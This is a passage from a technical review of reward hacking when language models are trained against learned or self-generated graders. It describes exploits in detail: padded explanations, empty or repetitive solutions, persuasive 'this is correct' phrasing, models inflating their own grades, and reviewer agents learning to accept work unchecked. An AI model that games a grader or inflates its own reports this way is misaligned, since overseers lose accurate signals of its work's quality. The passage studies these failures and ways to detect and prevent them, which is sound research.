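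Cheng and colleagues' selector also learned from human labels, yet the same policy trained against it for 270 steps before hacking began, so the result doesn't show that human labels make a selector easier to exploit. The unlabelled selector could be exploited too, since the general model Qwen2.5-7B exploited both before training ended. For some hacked runs, Gadetsky and colleagues report accuracy from the last checkpoint before the hacking, so those figures describe the policy at its best rather than after further training.

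The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to play ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The selector, which had learned from 10,000 recorded games, estimated the chance of success after each action. During training, the model's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70%, while the selector's score on validation tasks kept rising.

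Choudhury also trained several selectors on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them. But all their scores rose together, probably because selectors with the same design and similar data share many of their errors.

### Why DeepSeek stopped using process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model of that name, is the best-known account of a laboratory abandoning these methods. It lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, DeepSeek wrote that a learned process reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes more resources and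 complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, using a value model to guide the search and then training both models on the results. Text offers far more continuations than chess offers moves, and limiting how many the search explored could leave it stuck on a poor one. The quality of every step also depended on the value model, which was hard to train. DeepSeek said its failures didn't prove that process reward models or tree search couldn't work, and it still considered process reward models useful for reranking answers and for guided search.

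DeepSeek still used learned reward models in the final stage of R1's training, for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no exact check exists. In the version published in *Nature* later in 2025, DeepSeek explained that it used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

Work published since then supports part of this account. Cheng and colleagues agree that hacking is inevitable with a process reward model alone, but their min-form runs show that a policy can improve a good deal before hacking begins. Rahman's group reports a selector that did better than an exact check. These experiments used policies of at most 7 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they don't show whether the methods are worth the resources they require at the scale DeepSeek had in mind.

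### An experiment with a known true reward

Most studies of reward hacking judge the policy by its final answers or by another model's scores, both imperfect measures of quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task in which a program can calculate the quality of an explanation exactly.

The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the type of login and whether the message contains personal data, which gives 124,416 possible requests. The program tries all the alternatives to find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that settles the decision whatever values the others take, but no longer does if any one feature is removed from the set.

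An explanation's precision P is the share of its cited features that belong to any such reason. Its recall R is the largest share of a single reason that it covers. The true reward is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.

The policy was Qwen3-4B, which the researchers first trained on example explanations. They then trained it for 150 steps against the exact reward, and separately against selectors with deliberate faults. Most of these selectors were short programs, but one used a language model to identify the cited features. The table gives the final true reward on 96 requests from rule sets that the policy hadn't trained on. This reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they are from two random seeds.

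| Selector | Selection error | Average error in score | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Accepts any set of features that settles the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measures recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
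| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Has one access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |

Arunkumar and colleagues divide the results into four types.

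The policy exploited the two selectors that did not penalize unnecessary features. If three features settle a decision, those three plus five irrelevant ones also settle it, so the policy learned to cite nearly everything. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55, but the selector gave it 1.00. In the first run with this selector, the average true reward on the 96 test requests fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the selector gave an average of 0.940. The explanations also got shorter as they cited more features, so a developer who monitored only length would have missed the exploit.

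The selector that checked only the stated decision gave the policy little feedback, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and received the full score. The training method relies on score differences within a group of answers, and in 137 of the 150 steps there were none.

The policy still received feedback at every step, but random misreading made much of it wrong. At a 15% error rate, the selector misread at least one of the ten features in about 80% of explanations.

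The last three selectors did little harm. Their scores were often too high or too low, but they usually put explanations in the right order. The selector that used a language model gave the untrained policy's explanations an average score of 0.884 when the true figure was 0.731, so the researchers expected the policy to hack it. But the audit described below pointed to little damage, and the policy did about as well as it did with the exact reward.

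### Predicting the failure before training

The audit requires no training run. The researchers wrote test explanations, controlling exactly which features each one cited. Some were faithful, some were incomplete, some cited every feature, and some cited only irrelevant features. The researchers scored these explanations with each selector, then calculated the selector's selection error and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. A short pilot run then showed how often the answers in a group received different scores.

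Together these measurements indicate the type of failure. A selector with a low selection error should be harmless. If the error is high and the scores are too high, the policy will probably hack the selector, or learn almost nothing if the scores are nearly identical. If the error is high but the scores are too low, dilution is likely.

Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for damage, which they define as the final true reward under the exact selector minus the final true reward under the faulty one:

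damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which scores differed within the group. The constant β was 1.81 for selectors that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first run of the selector that accepted any sufficient set, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula gives damage of 0.207, compared with a measured 0.204.

That close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula didn't predict the results of the first set of training runs. The researchers ran the audit used in the formula after those runs had finished. They had expected padding from that selector before training against it, but hadn't made a dated record of the prediction.

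A second implementation tested these results with different software, two policy models and predictions recorded in advance. The size of the damage did not replicate. In the first set of runs, the selector that accepted any sufficient set caused average damage of 0.218. In ten new runs, the damage was between 0.017 and 0.096. For one of these runs, the formula had predicted 0.311, but the actual damage was 0.084. None of the possible causes tested, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, explained the difference.

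The same types of failure recurred. The damage from this selector was positive in all ten runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven. The policy again cited more features than it did under the exact reward. The audit is therefore useful for anticipating which failures may occur, but not how severe they will be.

Damage also includes progress the policy failed to make. In the first set of runs, the policy trained against this selector lost an average of 0.078 from its starting point, but it would have gained 0.140 if trained on the exact reward. The 0.218 is the sum of the loss and the missed gain.

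The paper recommends preferring selectors that score too low when a perfect one isn't available. The evidence for this is mixed. In the first set of runs, misreading 15% of the features did about as much damage as ignoring unnecessary ones. The selectors that scored too high look worse in the formula because it adjusts for how many training steps had any effect. The second implementation supports the recommendation more directly. There, the same misreading reduced performance by less than 0.02, while the two hacked selectors reduced it by 0.08 to 0.12 with the same training settings.

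In tests on five real sets of access rules, the hacked policy still cited almost every feature, with a recall of 0.965. Its combined score, 0.779, was nevertheless the highest of any version tested, although the differences could be due to chance. Padding lowers the combined score only slightly on these rule sets, so a developer who looked only at that score wouldn't have noticed the padding.

The exact figures apply only to small models and a narrow task. Other developers can use the same audit without an exact reward, because they often know which of two test answers is better. For example, a selector should prefer a correct solution to the same solution with a mistake inserted, and a concise list of reasons to one padded with irrelevant ones. But the audit can find only faults that its test answers expose. Without the padded explanations, the selector that accepted any sufficient set would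 have looked much safer.

### Does changing the scoring rule help?

The minimum delays the collapse, but it can't make the selector recognise that a reply is empty.

Another approach is to make every step score zero or less. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trained a selector to estimate h, the chance that a step puts the solution beyond recovery, given that the earlier steps haven't. The reward for the step is log(1 − h). These rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution succeeds, so an extra step can never raise the total. If each empty step has an h of 0.2, six of them total −1.34 and twelve total −2.68.

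The researchers report that with other process reward models, accuracy fell while reward rose, whereas training with their own model matched training with an exact check. The rule could still favour very short answers, since an answer with one empty step would total only −0.22. The rule's safety depends on the selector predicting that such an answer will fail.

### Does an exact check help?

The strongest protection is to multiply the selector's score by an exact check of the final answer, so that an empty reply or a padded wrong solution gets no reward. But this requires a known answer for every training problem, and a developer with those answers could use the exact check alone. The selector would only help rank solutions that are already correct.

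Cheng and colleagues supplied known answers for only 10% of the problems and added 1 to the reward when the policy's answer matched. This kept training stable and produced their best policy, with an average accuracy of 53.3% compared with 49.3% for the selector alone. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. Two other policies gained two to three points overall, so known answers probably do help, but by less than the best policy's gain.

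Known answers for 10% of the problems may not be enough. If the policy can't tell which problems these are, a correct solution earns an average bonus of 0.1. Suppose replies are scored by their weakest step and an empty reply scores 0.8. A correct solution whose weakest step scores 0.75 beats it with a total of 0.85, but one whose weakest step scores 0.6 still loses with 0.7. When Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the method, their human-labelled selector still failed so quickly with Qwen2.5-Math-7B that they couldn't report a result. With Qwen2.5-7B, hacking cut short at least one run with each selector despite the known answers.

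A policy can also exploit an exact check that looks only at the final answer. In one run, Cheng's group doubled the weight of the selector's scores and again included known answers. At step 361, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions, which the check accepted because they ended in the right answer. By step 365, training had collapsed. The researchers tried using a program to detect repeated text and giving those solutions no reward, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

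### Does stopping early help?

Early stopping works if the developer can tell when to stop. The selector's score can't show this because it keeps rising, and in Choudhury's experiment a group of selectors couldn't show it either. The developer needs some problems with known answers, but far fewer than for training. On 100 problems, a fall in accuracy from 82% to 70% is about two standard errors, so a test of that size would probably reveal the decline, but not when it began.

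Frequent checkpoints matter because a collapse can take only a few steps. Cheng's group saved the policy every 50 steps and reported the best version, which is a form of early stopping. Choosing the best version by its benchmark results slightly inflates those results.

Tracking simple properties of the answers, such as length, number of steps, repetition and the number of reasons cited, also helps. In Arunkumar's first set of runs, two runs used a selector that accepted any sufficient set, and the number of features cited clearly distinguished them from the others within the first third of training. But a developer has to choose the right property in advance.

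Many training methods penalize the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, which acts as a softer form of early stopping. In the example at the start of this section, the best policy under a penalty of weight β is the one that the table shows after 1/β rounds. A weight of 0.1 would give the policy after ten rounds, with 92% accuracy. Cheng's and Rahman's groups both used a weight of 0.001, which would allow about 1,000 rounds in the example, long after traps had replaced almost every correct answer. The comparison is rough because their methods calculate and scale rewards differently.

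## How can a model and its selector come to reward wrong answers together?

Collusion is a state in which a policy and its co-trained selector both earn high reward for wrong answers. It can arise without intent if the selector's own training treats those answers as correct. A frozen selector can also overrate a wrong answer, but it is not rewarded for doing so. A co-trained selector receives feedback that could correct the error, but in collusion that feedback reinforces it.

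Let v be the selector's score for an answer, and let ℓ be the label the selector learns to predict, which is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". The policy's reward is v, and the selector's reward increases as v gets closer to ℓ. Both can get full reward for a wrong answer only if v and ℓ are both 1, which means the label is wrong too. When a policy grades its own answers, there may be no ℓ, and a single reward then trains both the answer and the grade.

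### A test for collusion

A developer can test for collusion by rescoring the policy's answers with a selector that was not used in the training. Rescoring them with a copy of the trained selector saved before training began also helps. The table gives invented average scores for four possible outcomes.

| What happened | Trained selector | Copy from before training | Outside selector | Answers correct |
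|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy improved | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% |
| Joint training created an error | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 30% |
| The selector had the error from the start | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 30% |
| All the selectors have the same error | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 30% |

The outside selector reveals the problem in the second and third rows, and the saved copy shows whether joint training caused it. In the last row, only known answers reveal the problem. The developer also needs some known answers when the selectors disagree, because joint training may have taught the selector to recognise good solutions that the others underrate.

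### Where the selector's labels come from

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that exploits majority voting by answering 0 to every problem. Whether a selector will also reward those answers depends on where its labels come from.

| Arrangement | What happens to a selector that accepts 0 |
|---|---|
| The policy grades itself | It shares in the policy's reward |
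| A separate selector learns from the policy's majority votes | It matches every label, since 0 wins every vote |
| A separate selector learns from ground-truth labels | It is wrong on nearly every problem, and training corrects it |

Self-grading and majority votes therefore allow a model and its selector to keep agreeing on wrong answers. Ground-truth labels work against this, but they don't remove every problem. If they cover only the final number, a selector can still learn to accept bad reasoning. The policy may also start writing kinds of answers that the selector hasn't yet trained on. And if most answers are correct, a selector can get a high reward by accepting everything.

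### When the policy's own grade is its reward

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tested the most direct form of self-grading. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions and, in two of three conditions, graded their own answers between 0 and 1. In the Selfgrade condition, that grade was the reward. In the Honest condition, the models also graded themselves, but an external measure of quality set the reward. In the Control condition, the models gave no grade and received the external reward. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence.

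On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, the average grade minus average accuracy, reached 0.92 for summaries under Selfgrade but only about 0.20 for film reviews.

Inflation on summaries was also about 0.55 in the Honest condition, where a high grade earned no reward. Giving the models control of their reward therefore added about 0.37. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from measuring accuracy with ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary that uses different words can score low, so a fair grade could look inflated.

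Africa and Ting also prove that inflating the grade is the best strategy. Suppose a grade of 1 is always available, and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. If future rewards count for γ times as much with each step, always giving a 1 is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing one honest step first is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is always positive. The proof explains why grades rise, but not why accuracy falls, since a model could answer correctly and still give itself a 1. Mistral did roughly this in arithmetic, where it inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75. Once every answer gets a 1, though, the reward no longer favours good answers over bad ones, so nothing in the training maintains accuracy.

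### Asking the model whether its answer is correct

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used a less direct form of self-grading. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote six solutions to each GSM8K problem. The same model, with its current parameters, was then given the problem and each solution and asked "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". Unlike Africa and Ting's method, this training didn't reward the model for saying "Yes". It changed how the model wrote solutions, which could alter its judgements as a side effect.

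Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to that of a policy trained with an exact check. Such a fast rise probably relied heavily on abilities the base model already had. But when the researchers kept training far beyond this point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer, and included lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

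The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. One low probability pulls this kind of average down sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.31. The policy therefore probably found wording that led most or all of the evaluators to give "Yes" a high probability, which is the last row of the table of outcomes.

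Rentschler and Roberts then included the correct answer in some of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy remained stable when 10% of the prompts contained the answer and declined only slightly when 1% did. They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

The logarithm may also help explain why so few examples were enough. Suppose that, without the true answer in the prompt, a persuasive wrong solution gets a "Yes" probability of 0.99 and a correct one gets 0.90. The wrong solution then leads by log(0.99/0.90), about 0.095. With the true answer in the prompt, suppose the correct solution gets 0.99 and the wrong one gets 0.0001, so the wrong one trails by 9.2. If 1% of prompts include the true answer, the average gain from persuasion is 0.094 and the average loss is 0.092, so they almost cancel. If the reward were the probability itself, the gain would be about nine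 times the loss.

This protection works only if the evaluator uses the correct answer it is given. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested also had the correct answer, and some still accepted empty responses. The 1% result comes from one policy on school mathematics, where comparing two whole numbers is easy.

The question used for self-evaluation also matters. In another experiment, the policy received the true answer with each training problem and a random answer with each test problem. Policies trained with an exact check, or with the question about correctness, mostly argued for whatever answer they received. A policy trained on whether the whole solution led logically from the problem to an answer was over 80% accurate. Self-evaluation can therefore encourage logical reasoning that an exact check of the final answer misses.

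### How much of the collapse came from joint training?

Accuracy also peaked and then fell with SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 as a frozen evaluator, so joint training was not necessary for the decline. Rentschler and Roberts compared the policy's live self-evaluation with evaluation by a frozen copy of the original model and found little difference. That comparison covered the period when accuracy was rising, so it doesn't show whether a live evaluator collapses sooner or more severely.

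The evidence suggests that ordinary reward hacking was the main cause. Three of the four evaluators in the ensemble were frozen, and the policy still raised its reward with wrong answers. The original model may already have tended to accept confident claims of correctness. The researchers could have tested this by scoring the collapsed policy's answers with the frozen copy. High scores would mean that the weakness was there from the start, rather than being created by joint training.

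Self-grading can also work for much longer when checking is far easier than solving. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters practised Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and checked their own solutions. The share of accurate rewards dropped at around step 200, then recovered and stayed above one half, while the true success rate kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, but a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. Checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, so the result may not apply to problems where a model must redo the reasoning to find a mistake.

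### When the policy supplies the labels

A self-rewarding language model produces its own training labels by writing several answers and judging which are better. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of extracting a preference from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They asked the model to judge the answers, and they measured how much more likely training had made each answer, which the training method treats as an implicit score.

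Over three rounds, the model's two signals disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs. Two coin tosses would disagree about as often, so at least one signal must have been a poor guide to quality. Zhou and colleagues then trained the signals to agree, and trained the model only on pairs where they did. This improved the model's results on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 14%, as judged by GPT-4. The outside judge matters because two signals from one model could also learn to agree on the same mistakes.

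Majority voting avoids asking for a judgement. The policy answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common result earns 1. He and colleagues prove that this reward drives the policy towards its initial majority answer. In their analysis, a full round of training with a KL penalty of weight β changes the majority answer's probability p to

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

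Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a wrong answer starts at 40%, the correct one at 30%, and other answers make up the rest. With β = 1, the wrong answer reaches 64% after one round, 93% after three and 99% after five. By then the correct answer has dropped to 0.5%, while the average reward approaches 1.

The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote and that each update makes it more likely. The second assumption is slightly too weak, because the increases could shrink so quickly that p levels off at, say, 0.6. The conclusion follows if each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the value in the formula. The first assumption requires many samples. With only a few, the runner-up can win some votes, and the policy may converge on a different answer.

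This theorem concerns one problem at a time. If the policy always gave its initial majority answer to each problem, it would be as accurate as those majority answers, which are often more accurate than a single sample. This helps explain why majority-vote training works at first. In He and colleagues' experiments, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on about 17,000 problems initially matched or beat one trained on known answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

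These experiments used the vote itself as the reward. A separate selector that predicted the votes perfectly would give the same rewards and so lead to the same result. An imperfect selector might keep rejecting wrong answers for a while, if it had learned what correct solutions look like from problems where the majority was right. But as the policy converges on wrong answers, the selector learns from the new labels to accept them.

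### Why the collapse depends on the number of problems

He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. When they repeated the runs for three of the set sizes with three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512. They also trained on 32 problems for which almost all the majority answers were wrong. The policy came to give those wrong answers consistently, yet its accuracy on two separate competition sets improved. Rewarding wrong answers to a few problems therefore doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy on others.

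Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation. Each problem in Ding's model has two possible answers, + and −. With three samples per vote, training pushes a problem's log-odds by

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

on average, where p is the probability of +. The push is zero at p = 0.5, favours whichever answer is ahead, and is strongest when that answer has a probability of about 79%.

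Now suppose half the problems favour + and half favour −, each with 62% on its favoured answer. All the problems also share a parameter, such as a general preference for one answer, and at first their pushes on it cancel out. If chance moves this parameter slightly towards +, the problems that favour + push harder and those that favour − push less hard. The parameter then moves further towards +, and this can continue until every problem gets the same answer.

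With N problems, each one receives only 1/N of the training, so it settles on its own answer more slowly as N grows. The shared parameter receives pushes from all the problems and doesn't slow down. A larger training set therefore gives the shared preference more time to take over before the individual problems have settled. In Ding's simulations, collapse began when

λ² · N · log(F\* / F₀)

exceeded about 2.6. Here λ is the influence of the shared parameter, F\* is the strongest possible push (0.096) and F₀ is the push at the start. If λ is 0.1, the limit is about 500 problems for favourites that start at 62% and about 10,000 for favourites that start at 75%. Above 79%, a small shared preference dies out, whatever the number of problems.

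Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network that language models use. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This supports the mechanism, but the theory's predictions for individual runs were correct no more often than predicting collapse every time.

### Can exploration prevent the collapse?

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyse rewards that keep a policy's answers varied. In their simplest case, the policy is rewarded when its samples agree, while a pull of strength c moves it towards giving n answers equal probability. The policy always collapses onto one answer if c is below 1/n and always stays spread out if c is above n/(4(n − 1)). Between these values, the result depends on the policy's starting probabilities. For ten answers, the two values are 0.10 and 0.28. If the most likely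 of the ten starts at 30% and the others are equally likely, c has to exceed 0.23 to prevent collapse.

A more practical method adds a bonus for rare answers to the majority reward. An answer that appears k times among G samples gets a bonus of −c·log(k/G). Suppose the policy has nearly collapsed, so G − 1 samples agree and one differs. The majority answer earns 1 for winning the vote, but the odd one earns a larger bonus by c·log(G − 1). Training therefore favours the odd answer when

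c > 1 / log(G − 1)

which is 0.51 for eight samples. The bonus has to be part of the reward before the training method divides by the group's standard deviation. If the developer adds it afterwards, it needs to be about two to three times as large.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with c set to 0.6, using a 1.5-billion-parameter math model on 128 MATH500 problems, half of which had a wrong initial majority. With the bonus, at most 2% of the problems they counted had collapsed after 200 steps, compared with 66% to 79% without it.

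| Measure | Before training | Majority reward | Majority reward and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Coverage of 32 answers | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best-of-32 with a process reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

Without the bonus, the accuracy of a single answer rose to nearly 50%, as expected when a policy commits to majority answers that are right half the time. Adding the bonus preserved more correct answers for a selector to find but removed most of that gain. The untrained model still did best when a process reward model chose the answer, so either kind of training could reduce accuracy for a developer who already has a good selector.

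Exploration that treats all answers alike also can't correct a wrong majority. Hwang and Hwang prove that, for a single problem, such exploration preserves the order of the answers' probabilities. If a wrong answer starts at 40% and the correct one at 30%, the wrong one stays ahead. Changing the order requires information about which answer is correct.

Zhang and colleagues designed CoVo to get such information from the reasoning. It favours solutions whose intermediate steps already make their final answer more likely than the alternatives. On MATH, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 51.2% with CoVo and 51.8% with an exact check. But the reward still comes from the policy's own probabilities, so a policy that was certain from the first step that the answer was 0 would look perfectly consistent. CoVo's separate bonus for exploration would discourage such certainty.

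### When accepting everything pays

Ground-truth labels prevent a selector from earning reward for accepting a wrong answer, but they can still teach it to stop checking. Suppose 80% of a policy's answers are correct. A selector that checks each answer, and judges 75% of both correct and wrong answers accurately, is right 75% of the time. A selector that accepts everything is right 80% of the time.

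| | Accepts everything | Honest checker |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 80% | 75% |
| Answers accepted | 100% | 65% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 80% | 92% |
| Selection error | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Suppose a checker judges 75% of correct answers and 75% of wrong answers correctly. If training rewards the selector only for right verdicts, it will favour accepting everything over using this checker whenever the policy's accuracy is above 75%, even though the checker is far more useful. The incentive grows as the policy improves. The selector loses reward on each wrong answer it accepts, so this isn't collusion in the strict sense, but the policy still earns full reward for its wrong answers. Giving correct and wrong answers equal total weight in the selector's training would remove the advantage, since accepting everything would then score 50% and the checker would still score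 75%.

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu et al., 2026) studies this incentive in pairs of AI agents that review each other's work. Each agent completes a task, and its partner may accept the work only after reading the full log of how the agent did it. The logs are too long to send, so the rules require both agents to reject. But each agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the work is actually correct. Since 87% of the work is correct, accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

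The agents, copies of Qwen3.6-27B, learned this without changes to their parameters. They wrote themselves notes after each round, and when told that a rejection had been wrong, they often wrote that they should relax the rule. Over ten rounds, both agents accepted without the log 65% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, which is a broader use of the word because most of the accepted work was correct.

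A penalty for accepting wrong work may not solve the problem. Suppose a right verdict earns 1, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting wrong work costs an extra λ. If a share p of the work is correct, accepting without evidence still pays when

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty therefore has to exceed about 11 when p is 0.87, 36 when p is 0.95 and 196 when p is 0.99. A developer would have to keep raising it as the agents improved.

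PROVE instead makes the reward depend on evidence. Without the full log, accepting earns −1 and rejecting earns 0, whether or not the work is correct. With the log, a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. The method also rewards the agents for completing their own tasks. Training on 192 six-round interactions reduced joint acceptance without the log from 65% to 1% in ten-round tests. Task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When paired with an untrained agent, a trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts.

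The reward depends on whether the log arrived, but not on whether the agent read it. Once the log is there, an agent that accepts everything gets an average reward of 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74, while one that reads carefully and is right 80% of the time gets only 0.60. The results are consistent with this weakness. In tests where the agents could send full logs, the published rates imply that trained agents accepted 15 of 28 wrong pieces of work and untrained agents accepted 18 of 26.

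## What keeps a selector accurate when it is trained alongside the model?

A selector trained alongside a model can stay accurate if it keeps learning from the model's current answers, with labels from an independent source such as known answers or program tests. Several designs have worked this way, but their experiments don't separate the benefit of updating the selector from the benefit of giving it more labels.

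### Why update the selector at all?

A frozen selector goes out of date because training changes the answers it judges. Choudhury therefore retrains the selector on new games in each round. The next policy must also stay close to the one that played those games, since the selector can become less accurate as the policy moves away from them.

Fresh answers also expose the policy's exploits, and the more often the policy produces an exploit, the more examples the developer has for correcting the selector. In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 10 traps before training and about 200 after 20 rounds.

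But the labels must mark those traps as wrong, or retraining can lead to the collusion described earlier. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stops improving or gets worse.

### Cooper: updating the selector at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) train a 1.5-billion-parameter selector that reads a problem, its known answer and the policy's solution. A simple rule that only compared the two answers would miss correct answers written in an unexpected form. The researchers tested one such rule, a program called Math-Verify, on 1,098 solutions. It accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, so its precision was 96%. The set contained 549 correct solutions, so its recall was only 63%.

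Cooper uses the rule only where it is reliable. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. The selector scores them, and the scores serve as the policy's reward.
2. From the solutions that the rule accepts, the program picks one at random as the positive example.
3. A language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the rule still accepts the result, the model tries again.
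4. The selector learns to score the original above the corrupted copy, using the Bradley–Terry loss from preference training. If there is no valid pair, the selector skips that problem.

Of the 738 solutions the rule rejected, 204 were correct, so a selector trained with these rejects as negative examples would learn to make the same mistakes. Creating negative examples by corrupting confirmed solutions is less simple but mostly avoids this problem. However, the rule also checks the corrupted copies, so a copy that is still correct but oddly written could be used as a negative example.

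It is less obvious how these pairs stop reward hacking, because the negatives are made by rewriting correct solutions, not taken from the policy's own exploits. The pairs may work because their two solutions share most of their wording, so the selector can't tell them apart by style and has to compare the answers.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks. For the frozen selector with Qwen, the paper reports an average of 38.9%, but the five scores average 29.2%.

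| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Frozen selector | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

At about step 120 of the frozen-selector run, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and accuracy on MATH500 began to collapse, while Cooper's reward stayed around 0.5.

The paper's headline gain of 0.54% is the percentage-point difference between Cooper and the rule alone for Qwen, which is small enough that it could be chance variation between training runs. Cooper was clearly better than the frozen selector, but it needs a known answer for every training problem, and a developer with those answers could do almost as well with the rule alone.

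The selector's accuracy on a fixed test set stayed near 89.7% throughout Cooper's training. The frozen selector had scored 89.4% on the same test before the policy exploited that selector, so the test scores did not indicate which selector would fail.

### RL Tango and PRIME: learning from final answers

*RL Tango* (2025), from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, trains a generative selector by reinforcement learning. The selector judges each step of a solution and then gives a verdict on the whole. Its reward is 1 if the verdict agrees with an exact check of the final answer, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. No one labels the individual steps.

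The selector first trains alone for 40 steps. After that, the policy gets three updates for each selector update. The policy's reward combines the exact check with the selector's judgements of its steps.

Most of the policy's early solutions were wrong, and in initial attempts the selector learned to call everything incorrect, the reverse of the accept-everything problem described earlier. The researchers fixed this by weighting correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their numbers. If 90 of 100 solutions are wrong, each correct one counts three times as much as each wrong one, so the wrong solutions have three times the total weight of the correct ones instead of nine.

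Tango's step rewards follow the same formula that led Rahman and colleagues' policy to merge whole solutions into one step. In Tango's main runs, however, these rewards start with 10% of the weight and fall to 0.1%, so the policy learns mostly from the exact check. This probably explains much of the stability of its training.

After 200 policy updates, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematical benchmarks, compared with 37.0% when it trained on the exact check alone. The selector also learned something about individual steps, averaging 43.9 on ProcessBench, while the Qwen team's selector, which was trained with step labels, scored 73.5.

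*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduced an earlier method, PRIME, which also updates the selector using only the policy's solutions and labels for their outcomes. The selector is itself a language model, and its score for a solution y is based on

log(π(y) / π₀(y))

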